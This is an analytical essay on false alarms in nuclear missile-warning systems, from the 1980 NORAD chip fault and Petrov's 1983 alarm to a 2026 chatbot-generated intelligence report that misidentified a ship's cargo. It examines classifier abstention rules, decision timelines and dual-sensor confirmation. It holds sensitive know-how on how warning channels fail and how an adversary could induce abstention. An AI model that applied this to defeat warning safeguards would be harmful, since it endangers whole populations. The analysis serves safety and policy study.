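The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the fullest account of the next alarm. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command's officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines, because the duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of an attack.

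The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command post received a warning of submarine-launched missiles. Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real launch would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

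Investigators traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that packaged NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the missile counts. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos at random. The false warnings returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error. The diagnosis is not certain, since Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again.

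The chip sat downstream of the computer that analysed the sensor data. A novelty detector beside a classifier on that computer would therefore have scored ordinary peacetime inputs and raised no flag while the screens at Strategic Air Command showed large numbers of missiles. A detector that scored the outgoing messages would probably have caught the fault, because missile counts that change at random don't resemble peacetime or a planned attack.

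NORAD's own repairs were simpler than either. After June 1980, it gave its staff a display of what they were sending to the other command posts, which they previously could not see, and added software that checked whether each outgoing message matched its input. It also removed missile counts from the line-test messages. Strategic Air Command changed its instructions to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

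### A satellite alarm in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm. In later accounts, he said that he found the small number of missiles suspicious, distrusted the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radars. He also said his judgement was partly a guess.

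Petrov's job was to report to superiors, who had other sensors to consult and would have had to persuade the political leadership to launch. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore overstates his role when it says that only his doubts stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles in retaliation. Reporting the alarm as a real attack could still have been very dangerous that year, when Soviet leaders feared that the United States was preparing to strike first.

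Sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle probably caused the false alarm. The Soviet software classified the reflections as missile plumes, so an out-of-distribution detector using the same features might have scored them as typical of a launch. A separate monitor that checked the positions of the Sun and the satellite would have had a better chance of flagging the problem, because the system had been in service for little more than a year and had rarely operated with them in that arrangement near the autumn equinox.

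On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled the start of an attack, perhaps a single missile fired from a submarine to blind the radars before the main strike. Russian officers tracked it for several minutes until its path showed that it was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated his nuclear command system, according to IPS, though some specialists doubt that Russia came close to deciding to launch.

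A novelty detector might well have flagged this rocket, because scientists had not launched one so large from that site before. The flag would have been correct, but it would have done little to show whether the rocket was a weapon, since a new weapon would also have been unfamiliar. The most useful information was in a notice that Norway had sent to Moscow weeks earlier, but it never reached the radar crews.

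### Evidence from outside the sensor data

Records of smaller alarms show people using the same kinds of evidence. The main sources are memos to Brzezinski from a military aide, William Odom: *Daily Report Item* (1978), *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) and *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) covers two more mistakes during tests.

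| Date | What set off the alarm | What settled it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 1978 | Computer error at a radar that sees missiles late in flight | NORAD found the error; other sensors should have seen an attack first | 7 minutes |
| 3 October 1979 | Radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile | No second radar saw it; the predicted impact time passed | Minutes |
| 5 March 1980 | Radar computer treated one simulated target as real | Staff knew that a test was under way | At once |
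| 6 March 1980 | Operator in Australia set a switch wrongly, and test data went out as real | Users had three days' notice of the test | About 4 minutes |
| 14–15 March 1980 | Soviet training launch that might have been heading for Alaska, Canada or Oregon | Further tracking showed where the missiles would land | 5 minutes |

In the June 1978 case, Odom thought from the start that an attack was very unlikely, because that radar came near the end of the warning sequence. He was reasoning about how an attack would unfold, which a detector that scored only that radar's tracks could not do.

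The October 1979 false alarm shows that confidence scores can mislead. The radar reported a missile with "high confidence", and Odom described hearing NORAD repeat the phrase with four or five minutes left. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence. That track was accurate, but the object was space debris. Officers could tell very little from an accurate track about whether the object was a weapon.

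The tests of March 1980 repeated much of what had gone wrong in November, when people mistook simulated data for real data. This time a general monitored each test, and everyone involved expected at least the second. The data may have looked no stranger than in November, but people recognised them as simulated because they knew a test was under way.

Political calm is probably the most powerful piece of context, and the least dependable. By Bayes' rule, a display that is 10,000 times as likely during an attack as at any other time multiplies the odds of attack by 10,000. If officers start with odds of one in a million, as they might with Khrushchev in New York, the display raises them to only one in a hundred. If a crisis has already raised those starting odds to one in a thousand, the same display raises them to ten to one in favor of an attack. An officer who correctly dismisses a warning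 in peacetime could therefore reasonably believe the same display in a crisis.

The size of the apparent attack is no more reliable as a guide. Petrov could doubt an attack of five missiles, but NORAD's staff in 1979 saw about as many as they would have expected in a real war. An enemy might also begin with a few missiles to blind sensors or kill leaders, as Russian officers feared in 1995.

Comparison with other sensors was more reliable, and it settled the alarms of 1979 and 1980. The United States had designed its system to allow this comparison, using infrared satellites and radars that depend on different physics. Officers were checking whether two sources agreed about the same event, while an out-of-distribution detector checks whether the input is unfamiliar. The two sources could have agreed even if both were reporting something new.

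### Cases that ended well

All six alarms ended without a nuclear launch, but they are a poor sample because if one had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Six successes would be weak statistical evidence even without this problem. If each alarm had the same chance of ending in disaster, six good outcomes would be compatible at 95% confidence with a chance as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. The true figure is surely far lower, but the reason to think so is the safeguards, which kept these officers from launching anything themselves, rather than the six good outcomes.

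Officials at the time drew a more reassuring lesson. Brown told Carter that the people involved in 1979 had acted responsibly, and Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They were right insofar as people did recognise the false data. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, objects that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis could have led to a more dangerous response. If real missiles had been in the air, the check that exposed the false data in 1979 would have been much harder to interpret.

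American precautions could also have looked alarming from Moscow. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, a defence official said only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." Fighters and command aircraft taking off at night are the kind of unusual input that the Soviet side would flag.

Hart and Goldwater also raised the opposite danger. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray data. People who correctly dismiss a false warning may be slower to believe a true one soon afterwards, but none of the six alarms tested this.

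The institutions were also worse than the duty officers at recognising trouble. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979 but was refused the money. In March 1980, about a week after the two tests in which simulated data again passed as real, Hartinger wrote that strict safeguards would prevent a repetition. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

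People outside nuclear warning have missed obvious signs of trouble for weeks. Before the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in December 2024, the electronic identification system had failed repeatedly, and the data link between ships and aircraft had noticeably worsened. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, investigators found that the strike group had left the identification failures largely unaddressed. Software that keeps a running total of faults has an advantage over people because its sensitivity doesn't decline as faults become routine, provided nobody retrains it to treat them as normal.

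Human involvement is also not enough to prevent a disastrous targeting error. In 2026, an American missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Sources said people were responsible, not AI as critics had suspected, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

### The Chinese ship in 2026

The most recent close call involved a chatbot rather than a warning system. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation when officials found that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. CNN first reported the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence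 report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes one of CNN's anonymous sources, who called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) adds that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command and used a language model to generate the report itself.

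Brittiney V's *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026), a newsletter summary of CNN's story, is a weaker source but has more detail. In this version, the analyst used AI twice, first to interpret the ship's cargo list alongside secret intercepts, then to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when someone looked into the report and found the mistake.

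A novelty detector would likely have missed this error unless the cargo list contained something very unusual. Cargo lists are ordinary documents, and a chatbot's training data probably contain many of them. The chatbot drew the wrong conclusion from a familiar kind of input.

The second use of AI, if it happened as described, also made the mistake harder for people to notice. In June 1980 officers could see that the missile counts made no sense, but the ship report would have looked like any other finished intelligence, whatever the quality of its reasoning. The war also made the report more believable, much as a crisis would do for a false missile warning.

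Someone found the error by going back to the evidence behind the report, just as officers in 1979 went back to the satellites and radars. The people rechecking the report had more time than anyone has during a missile warning, and they still finished only shortly before the planned boarding.

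## What abstention means when minutes count

When a warning classifier abstains, the person who takes over may have only a few minutes to classify the track. Whether the classifier should abstain therefore depends on how much harm the delay could do and how well that person can judge the track.

### When to abstain

The standard rule for abstaining comes from the computer scientist C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the classifier's top class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should abstain when

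p < 1 − c

With c at 0.2, the classifier answers only when its top class has a probability of at least 80%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it doesn't need the exact probability, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. If c is above 0.5, a two-class classifier should never abstain, since one class always has a probability of at least 50%.

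In missile warning the two possible errors have different costs. Let p now be the probability that a track is a real missile, M the cost of calling a real missile "false", and F the cost of calling a false track "real". On average, the answer "false" costs pM, the answer "real" costs (1 − p)F, and abstaining still costs c. The cheapest choice is:

- "false" if p < c/M
- "real" if p > 1 − c/F
- abstention if p lies between the two thresholds

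*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives these thresholds along with a limit on c. Abstaining is worthwhile only if c is less than MF/(M + F). With F fixed at 1, the thresholds move like this:

| Cost of a missed attack (M) | Cost of abstaining (c) | Answer "false" below | Answer "real" above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 80% |
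| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99% | 1% |

Weighting a missed attack 100 times as heavily hardly changes when the classifier should say "real", but it means the classifier should almost never say "false". As time runs out and the penalty for abstaining, c, rises, the range for abstaining shrinks mostly from the top. A classifier that followed the rule would start calling tracks "real" when the probability that they were real was 10%, then 1%. Time pressure therefore makes the classifier raise alarms on doubtful tracks, as long as missing an attack is the worse error.

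The penalty for abstaining, c, also includes the mistakes of whoever takes over. Suppose the penalty is 1 for either kind of error and 0.05 for the delay, and the operator is wrong about 15% of the doubtful tracks. Then c is 0.2. If the tracks are so strange that the operator is wrong about 40% of them, c is 0.45, and the classifier should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 55%.

All of this assumes p is correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. A threshold of 0.2% is especially demanding. To show with 95% confidence that real missiles make up less than 0.2% of the tracks a classifier dismisses, engineers would need about 1,500 dismissed tracks with no real missiles among them. Northrop Grumman's study had enough tracks for that, but nobody could collect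 1,500 tracks of an unfamiliar kind.

Novelty flags can help the classifier decide when to abstain. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that the best rule for abstaining can depend on the gap between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones. Nobody can measure that gap for a single unfamiliar track, but a low familiarity score suggests that it may be large. The classifier could then abstain even if its p was far from both thresholds.

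### From launch to impact

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a submarine-launched missile can arrive in 10 to 15, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015). The group opposes keeping missiles on high alert, and its *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) estimates how the United States would use that time. Sensors would detect the missile within three minutes of launch. The warning crew would have three or four minutes at most to decide whether the warning was genuine and pass it on. Senior officers would confer and brief the president in a minute or less, and the president would have at most 12 minutes to decide.

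Planners also allow at least five minutes for the launch sequence, according to Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) in *Prove It Before You Use It*. Together, these figures give the timetable below, in minutes after the enemy's launch. The five minutes for the first conference are the time left over after the other estimates.

| Step | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine-launched missile, 15-minute flight |
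|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | By 3 | By 3 |
| Crew assesses and reports it | 3–7 | 3–7 |
| Senior officers confer | 7–12 | No time |
| Officers brief the president | 12–13 | 7–8 |
| President decides | 13–25 | 8–10 |
| Crews launch land-based missiles | 25–30 | 10–15 |

If the submarine's missile took only ten minutes, the launch sequence would have to begin at minute five, before the warning crew's report was due.

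NTI estimates that launching American land-based missiles takes only two minutes, which would leave a little more time to decide. But the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best, even if the attack comes from land-based missiles, because establishing that an attack is under way takes so much of the half hour.

Falcone and colleagues open their article with a fictional sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. This is the shortest time limit for the warning crew. It may be close to real practice, but it is not a published rule.

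### An abstention at minute two

Suppose a satellite detects a missile soon after launch, and the classifier abstains at minute two. The track goes to an operator in the squadron that runs the infrared satellites. The operator has three or four minutes by the Union of Concerned Scientists' estimate, or less than two under the fictional limit.

In that time, the operator can examine the raw infrared signal, check the sensor's settings, look for an announced launch from the same place, and ask a colleague for a second opinion. An abstention is useful only if the system also gives the operator the evidence. The sergeant in the story used to check alarms against the raw data and the sensor's settings, but he can't access the raw data in the modernised system. If that system abstained, he would have to classify the track with very little evidence.

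Other people would also be working on the case. *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes NORAD's command director contacting sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference. Today they would also look for confirmation from a second kind of sensor. Analysts also consider the international situation, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses.

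The crew must then tell its superiors how confident it is. Falcone and colleagues write that officers alert the White House when sensor data indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence". If the crew has run out of time and reports low confidence, the classifier's abstention may have the same effect as the answer "false".

Crews also have reasons to avoid reporting doubt. In two past false alarms, warning staff reportedly took eight minutes to sort through confusing data, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says both crews lost their posts as a result. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), an official profile of a missile-warning officer, describes the operations floor as having "no room for hesitation". An operator there may guess rather than report that the classifier abstained.

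### What to do when nobody has an answer

Once time runs out, the effect of an abstention depends on what the procedure does next. It amounts to "all clear" if the display hides tracks that have no verdict, or "danger" if the display sounds an alarm for them.

The same costs show which default is better. Treating an unresolved track as dangerous is cheaper on average when

p > F / (M + F)

In the earlier example of a whole-scene detector, a flagged event had about a 0.009% chance of being an attack. Treating it as dangerous would make sense only if missing an attack were at least 11,000 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. That is easily true if the response is to have a second operator look at the screen. It is much less clear for sending bombers into the air, and it cannot be true of launching nuclear missiles, because a mistaken launch could be as disastrous as a missed attack.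 An abstention should therefore be enough to trigger minor, reversible steps, but should not count as evidence for a launch.

American procedures for regional warning already cover what to do when someone doesn't respond. As Hayes describes the 2011 instruction, the unit that detects a missile opens a voice conference and polls the commands. If a command doesn't respond, the unit says "Nothing Heard" and carries on, and someone normally tries to reach the missing command on another line. A key user who has to leave announces it, so the others know that user already has the necessary information. If the Missile Warning Center can't take part, the unit that opened the conference runs it. Staff at the center also give users a "worst case" account of the event and identify anything they know to be false.

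A classifier's abstention could work similarly. The display would show "no answer: unfamiliar track", name the person now responsible, and keep the track visible until that person closed the case. This would also distinguish an abstention from a computer crash, which gives no answer either.

For a targeting classifier, the safest default is usually not to fire. Self-defence is the difficult exception, as it was for the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

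The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows what can happen when people misread the absence of a warning. France's accident investigator, the BEA (2012), found that ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings disagreed. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the stall continued. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

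### Taking over at short notice

Studies of automated driving provide some of the best measurements of how quickly people can take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and those who had been doing another task were slower and their times varied more.

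People can also need time to regain full control after they take over. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. If a warning operator needed as long to understand an unfamiliar track, that would take about a third of a two-minute limit. An operator who has been watching the track all along might need less time, which is another argument against hiding tracks until the classifier abstains.

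Passing difficult cases to experts has shown better results in medicine. *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes software that learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a scan and when to leave it to doctors. In a test on existing breast scans, it would have produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual British practice of having two doctors read each scan, without missing more cancers, and cut the doctors' workload by 66%. Those doctors had seen many similar scans, but nobody has comparable experience with a new missile, so the operator may be no better than the classifier on the tracks that matter most.

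The wording of an abstention also matters. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi and colleagues (2022) had people judge wildlife photographs that an AI system had declined to classify. People did significantly better when they were told that the system had abstained but were not shown its tentative answer. A warning display should probably also report the abstention and hide the tentative answer, because an operator who reads "unfamiliar, perhaps false" with a minute left may settle for "false". None of these experiments tested missile-warning crews, and a driving simulator poorly reproduces the conditions of a possible nuclear attack.

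### The United States, Russia and China

The United States and Russia can both launch missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads arrive. In 2016 the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that each kept roughly 900 warheads ready to launch within minutes. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack" and say they would first consider data from several independent sensors and the international situation. Chambers and colleagues add that successive administrations have made it policy not to rely on this option.

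Bruce Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Soviet Union copied the American launch-on-warning policy but refused to let generals launch on their own authority, which American presidents had conditionally allowed. The Soviet Union also built a "dead hand" system to automate retaliation. Accounts differ over how automatic it was, but they usually describe loss of contact with the leadership as one condition for launch, alongside signs of nuclear explosions, so silence counted as evidence of danger but was not enough by itself to trigger a launch.

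Russia's published doctrine, revised in 2024, allows nuclear use if there is "reliable" information that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. An unexplained abstention shouldn't meet that standard, but the doctrine doesn't specify how officers decide what is reliable, or what they do when they can't tell.

China used to be the clearest contrast, because it stored its warheads separately from its missiles. In its 2025 report on China's military, the US Defense Department says China is now developing an "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese term for launching after an enemy's missiles take off but before they explode. According to the report, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. In *Launch on warning*, Gorgoń (2026) argues that these sensors and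 the chain of command are better evidence of the change in doctrine than the growing number of warheads.

In China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026), however, a defence ministry spokesperson repeated that China would never use nuclear weapons first and keeps its forces at the minimum it needs. A launch on accurate warning could arguably fit the no-first-use promise, since the enemy would already have fired, but a launch on a false warning would break it.

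*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) finds continuity in Chinese sources, with the size of the nuclear force following leaders' views of who the main adversary is. Chinese researchers now worry about the AI of that adversary, the United States. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Two researchers at a military academy in Beijing wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

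That is only a prediction about the United States, but a country that believes it may want to decide faster and tolerate fewer abstentions. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that such gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship between the two countries. The timing is also bad because false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A novelty detector on a new Chinese system would also start with too little data on what is familiar, as one would have on the new radar at Thule in 1960.

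### Whether to give up launching on warning

Defenders of launch on warning say the option helps deter a nuclear attack. In a study for Congress, Chambers and colleagues argue that Russia cannot count on destroying American land-based missiles in their silos if the president might launch them first. They consider a massive launch on a false warning extremely unlikely, since officers have identified every past false alarm before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. Even a president given a mistaken assessment would rarely have good reason to launch, because American submarines at sea would survive an attack.

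Chambers and colleagues also worry about the opposite error, in which a president is too unsure to act in time. A classifier that abstained during a real attack could contribute to this error. The concern about time is old. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968, published by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine-launched missiles.

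Critics reply that launching on warning is unnecessary because the submarines would survive a first strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to take its silo-based missiles off alert and remove launching on warning from its war plans. The Canadian Pugwash Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, proposes waiting for the first nuclear explosion before retaliating, so that a false warning alone could not start a war. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike too.

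The two sides also disagree about how free the president would be to wait. Chambers and colleagues say a launch is never the default. General Lee Butler, who commanded Strategic Air Command in the early 1990s, said planners had built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. If Butler was right, an abstention at minute two would pressure everyone later in the process to find an answer, even though the rules let them wait.

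Giving up launch on warning would reduce the harm from abstaining in two ways. Delay would do less damage because nobody would need an answer by minute 25, and a missed warning would do less damage because retaliation would not depend on it. In Chow's rule, both c and M would fall, but not to zero. Leaders would still need warning to reach shelter, bomber crews to take off, and missile defences to aim. The first few minutes would matter as much as ever for those purposes.

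Falcone and colleagues propose a compromise called "decide under attack", which they credit to the retired admiral James Winnefeld. The president could order a delayed strike after a warning, then cancel it if the warning proved false. The order would still stand if an attack killed the president or cut communications. This would give a crew more time to resolve an abstention, but a false warning followed by a communications failure could leave an order in force that nobody could cancel. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that the delay and backup communications would reduce it.

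An enemy who deliberately made the classifier abstain just before an attack would gain most if American retaliation depended on launching the silo-based missiles within half an hour. The enemy would gain much less if submarines could retaliate hours later, regardless of the classifier's output at minute two.

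## Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

When a warning classifier abstains, the obvious fallback is a sensor with different weaknesses. American missile warning has long relied on this idea, known as dual phenomenology, in which two types of sensor that depend on different physics, usually infrared and radar, confirm an attack. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater called it "a fundamental and critical design feature" of the system.

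### What each sensor can establish

An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile's exhaust plume soon after launch. The plume's position and motion show where and when the missile took off. The signal ends when the engine burns out, so the satellite cannot follow the warhead and can give only a rough estimate of where it will land.

A plume-like signal doesn't prove that a missile is present, because other hot or bright things can produce a similar signal. According to Hart and Goldwater, the 1980 system compared each infrared signature with those it had recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. Satellite warning therefore depended on similarity to past observations long before machine learning.

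A radar can track a warhead without a plume, so it can measure the distance and speed of one coasting through space. The equation of motion then gives the point of impact. The calculation works for any object moving under gravity alone, including a missile nobody has seen before.

The radar's main limitation is the horizon. Ignoring the slight bending of radio waves by the air, a radar on the ground can detect an object at height h from a distance along the Earth's surface of

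d = R arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km.

| Object | Height | Distance at which it rises above the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile near its highest point | 1,200 km | 3,600 km |
| Hypersonic glider | 50 km | 800 km |
| Cruise missile | 50 m | 25 km |

The two sensors measure different things, so different events trigger false alarms in them. The sunlit clouds that set off the Soviet satellite alarm in 1983 would not have looked like missiles on radar. The Moon set off a false alarm at the Thule radar in 1960, and a falling rocket body registered as a submarine-launched missile on an American radar in October 1979. Neither object had an exhaust plume for a satellite to detect.

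Neither sensor can show that a missile carries a nuclear warhead. Nuño and Standley, in War on the Rocks, point out that this becomes clear only at the end of the missile's track. American satellites also carry sensors to detect the distinctive flash of a nuclear explosion there. The flash is independent evidence of a nuclear attack, but it comes after the first warhead has exploded.

### What counts as coverage by both

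Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, defines "warning coverage" as the ability to detect land-based and submarine-launched missiles by dual phenomenology, meaning with two kinds of sensor. Warning coverage draws on separate green, yellow and red ratings for infrared and radar, which can hide how little the two overlap. If each covers 75% of the threat area, enough for green, both might cover only 50% of it.

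*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) states that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two different and independent sensor systems detect a threat. That cannot be true of every kind of alert, because the radar report of October 1979 led to a threat assessment conference by itself, and regional warning crews send reports without waiting for certainty. The requirement more likely applies to the formal judgement that North America is under attack.

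There is also no procedure that requires the president to take dual phenomenology into account, according to *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, a safety-engineering analysis that describes it as an aid to the launch decision.

### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose each channel wrongly reports an attack in one of every 1,000 harmless events. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one of every 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, harmless events.

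Now suppose that 1% of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects both. With p as the error rate of each channel and β as the shared fraction,

P(both wrong) = βp + (1 − β)²p²

= 0.00001 + 0.00000098 ≈ 0.000011

The two channels are now wrong together about once in 91,000 events, eleven times as often as before. The shared cause accounts for about nine in ten of these errors.

If engineers made each channel's independent errors ten times rarer but left the shared cause alone, the joint error rate would improve only slightly, to about one in 100,000. Halving the rate of errors from the shared cause would do more, bringing the joint rate to about one in 167,000.

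Engineers cannot easily show by testing that the shared fraction is small enough. To show with 95% confidence that both channels err together less than once in a million events, they would need about three million harmless events without a joint error. At 10,000 events a month, that would take 25 years, even if both sensors observed every event. Independence therefore has to come mainly from the design.

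### When one channel abstains

If the infrared classifier abstains, a radar report is no longer confirmation of anything. It is a single report. Suppose each channel detects 99% of attacks and, as before, wrongly reports one in 1,000 harmless events. If one event in a million is an attack, Bayes' rule gives:

| Evidence | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Radar report; infrared classifier abstains | 0.1% |
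| Both report an attack; 1% of errors share a cause | 8% |
| Both report an attack; errors independent | 50% |

Operators can recover some of the loss by examining the raw infrared data themselves, but a display that showed "confirmed by radar" after an abstention would seriously mislead them.

The fallback may also arrive too late for the operator. Hart and Goldwater expected radars to pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. An operator who has three or four minutes to resolve an abstention may have to report before the radar can detect anything. Radar data would be more useful to senior officers who join later.

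A new missile may be unfamiliar to the classifiers on both channels. If each classifier abstained independently on 5% of familiar events, both would abstain on only 0.25% of them, but on the new missile both might abstain almost every time. The radar's trajectory calculation would still work, since it needs no training examples. That makes it a better fallback than a second learned classifier, at least for missiles that don't manoeuvre.

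### How AI could make the channels less independent

A single model that combines both channels is the most direct threat to their independence. Saltini and colleagues expect the United States to use AI this way to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. The Defense Innovation Unit's request for software that merges radar, satellite and intelligence data supports that expectation.

Combining the data has a good statistical basis. Suppose each channel's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely its data are during an attack than otherwise. If the channels are independent and the scores are correct, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate catches more attacks than adding the scores and comparing the total with a threshold. Two moderately strong signals can add up to a clear warning that separate tests would miss.

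Scores on unfamiliar inputs are often wrong, and when a model adds the scores from two sensors, one wrong score can cause a false report. Suppose the threshold is 10, the infrared score is 12 and the radar score is −1, which means that the radar data count slightly against an attack. The total is 11, so the model reports an attack. If the infrared score came from an odd reflection that the model misread, the radar score was correct but too small to offset the error. A rule that required at least 5 from each sensor would have prevented the false report.

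Richter and Tom (2026) see this danger in China in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. China now has the infrared satellites and large radars that dual phenomenology requires, but its military researchers have published several designs that merge data from many sensors into a single assessment. Richter and Tom argue that merging can make it hard to trace a detection back to one type of sensor, and that operators under time pressure may trust the merged assessment instead of waiting for two separate ones. They conclude, though not with high confidence, that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology safeguard. Published research is weak evidence about secret launch procedures, which could require separate confirmation even if the warning system merges its data.

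Separate models can still share errors if they learn from the same labels. For example, engineers might label a radar track "missile" because the satellites reported a launch at the same time. If the satellites were wrong, the radar classifier would learn their mistake, and its later agreement with them would be weak evidence of a real launch.

The problem of sensors sharing software predates AI. In June 1980, officers could check the false warnings caused by a faulty NORAD chip because they also received data directly from the satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles. Data from the other radars, including those that would first detect intercontinental missiles, reached them only through NORAD. If an AI system processed every feed before anyone saw it, officers would have no direct data from any sensor to check its warnings against.

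An infrared alert can also change how people or software interpret the radar. Suppose the alert makes the radar's software lower its threshold, so that it wrongly confirms one harmless event in 50 instead of one in 1,000. Both channels would then be wrong once in 50,000 events, even though the sensors remained independent.

The software can save time by using the satellite's report to point the radar, without also using it to classify the echo. If the report does influence the classification, a command centre that then combines the radar result with the satellite's report will count the infrared evidence twice.

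### Where the radar comes late or not at all

Missiles with short flight times leave the least time for confirmation. Hart and Goldwater also warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts early in an attack. The radars might confirm the first missiles but be unavailable to confirm later ones.

Gliders are difficult for both satellites and radar. Satellites may detect the heat of the rocket that launches a glider, but the glider itself gives off much less. *Missile Warning Satellites*, a January 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, says that current warning satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track hypersonic weapons (quoted in The Cipher Brief). A glider 50 km up and moving at 3 km per second would reach a radar less than five minutes after rising above its horizon. Because the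 glider can turn, its radar track would not reliably show where it would land.

Cruise missiles are even harder to confirm. Their infrared signatures are weak, as Richter and Tom note. A ground radar might detect one only 25 km away, which leaves 100 seconds before impact if the missile flies at 250 metres per second. A radar on an aircraft 9 km up could detect the same missile from about 360 km. Saltini and colleagues include such aircraft among the sensors that can cross-check a satellite's report, but the aircraft has to be in the air and in the right place.

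An enemy may also attack the radars first. An Associated Press analysis in ABC News' *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026) found that early-warning systems were among Iran's first targets in the 2026 war.

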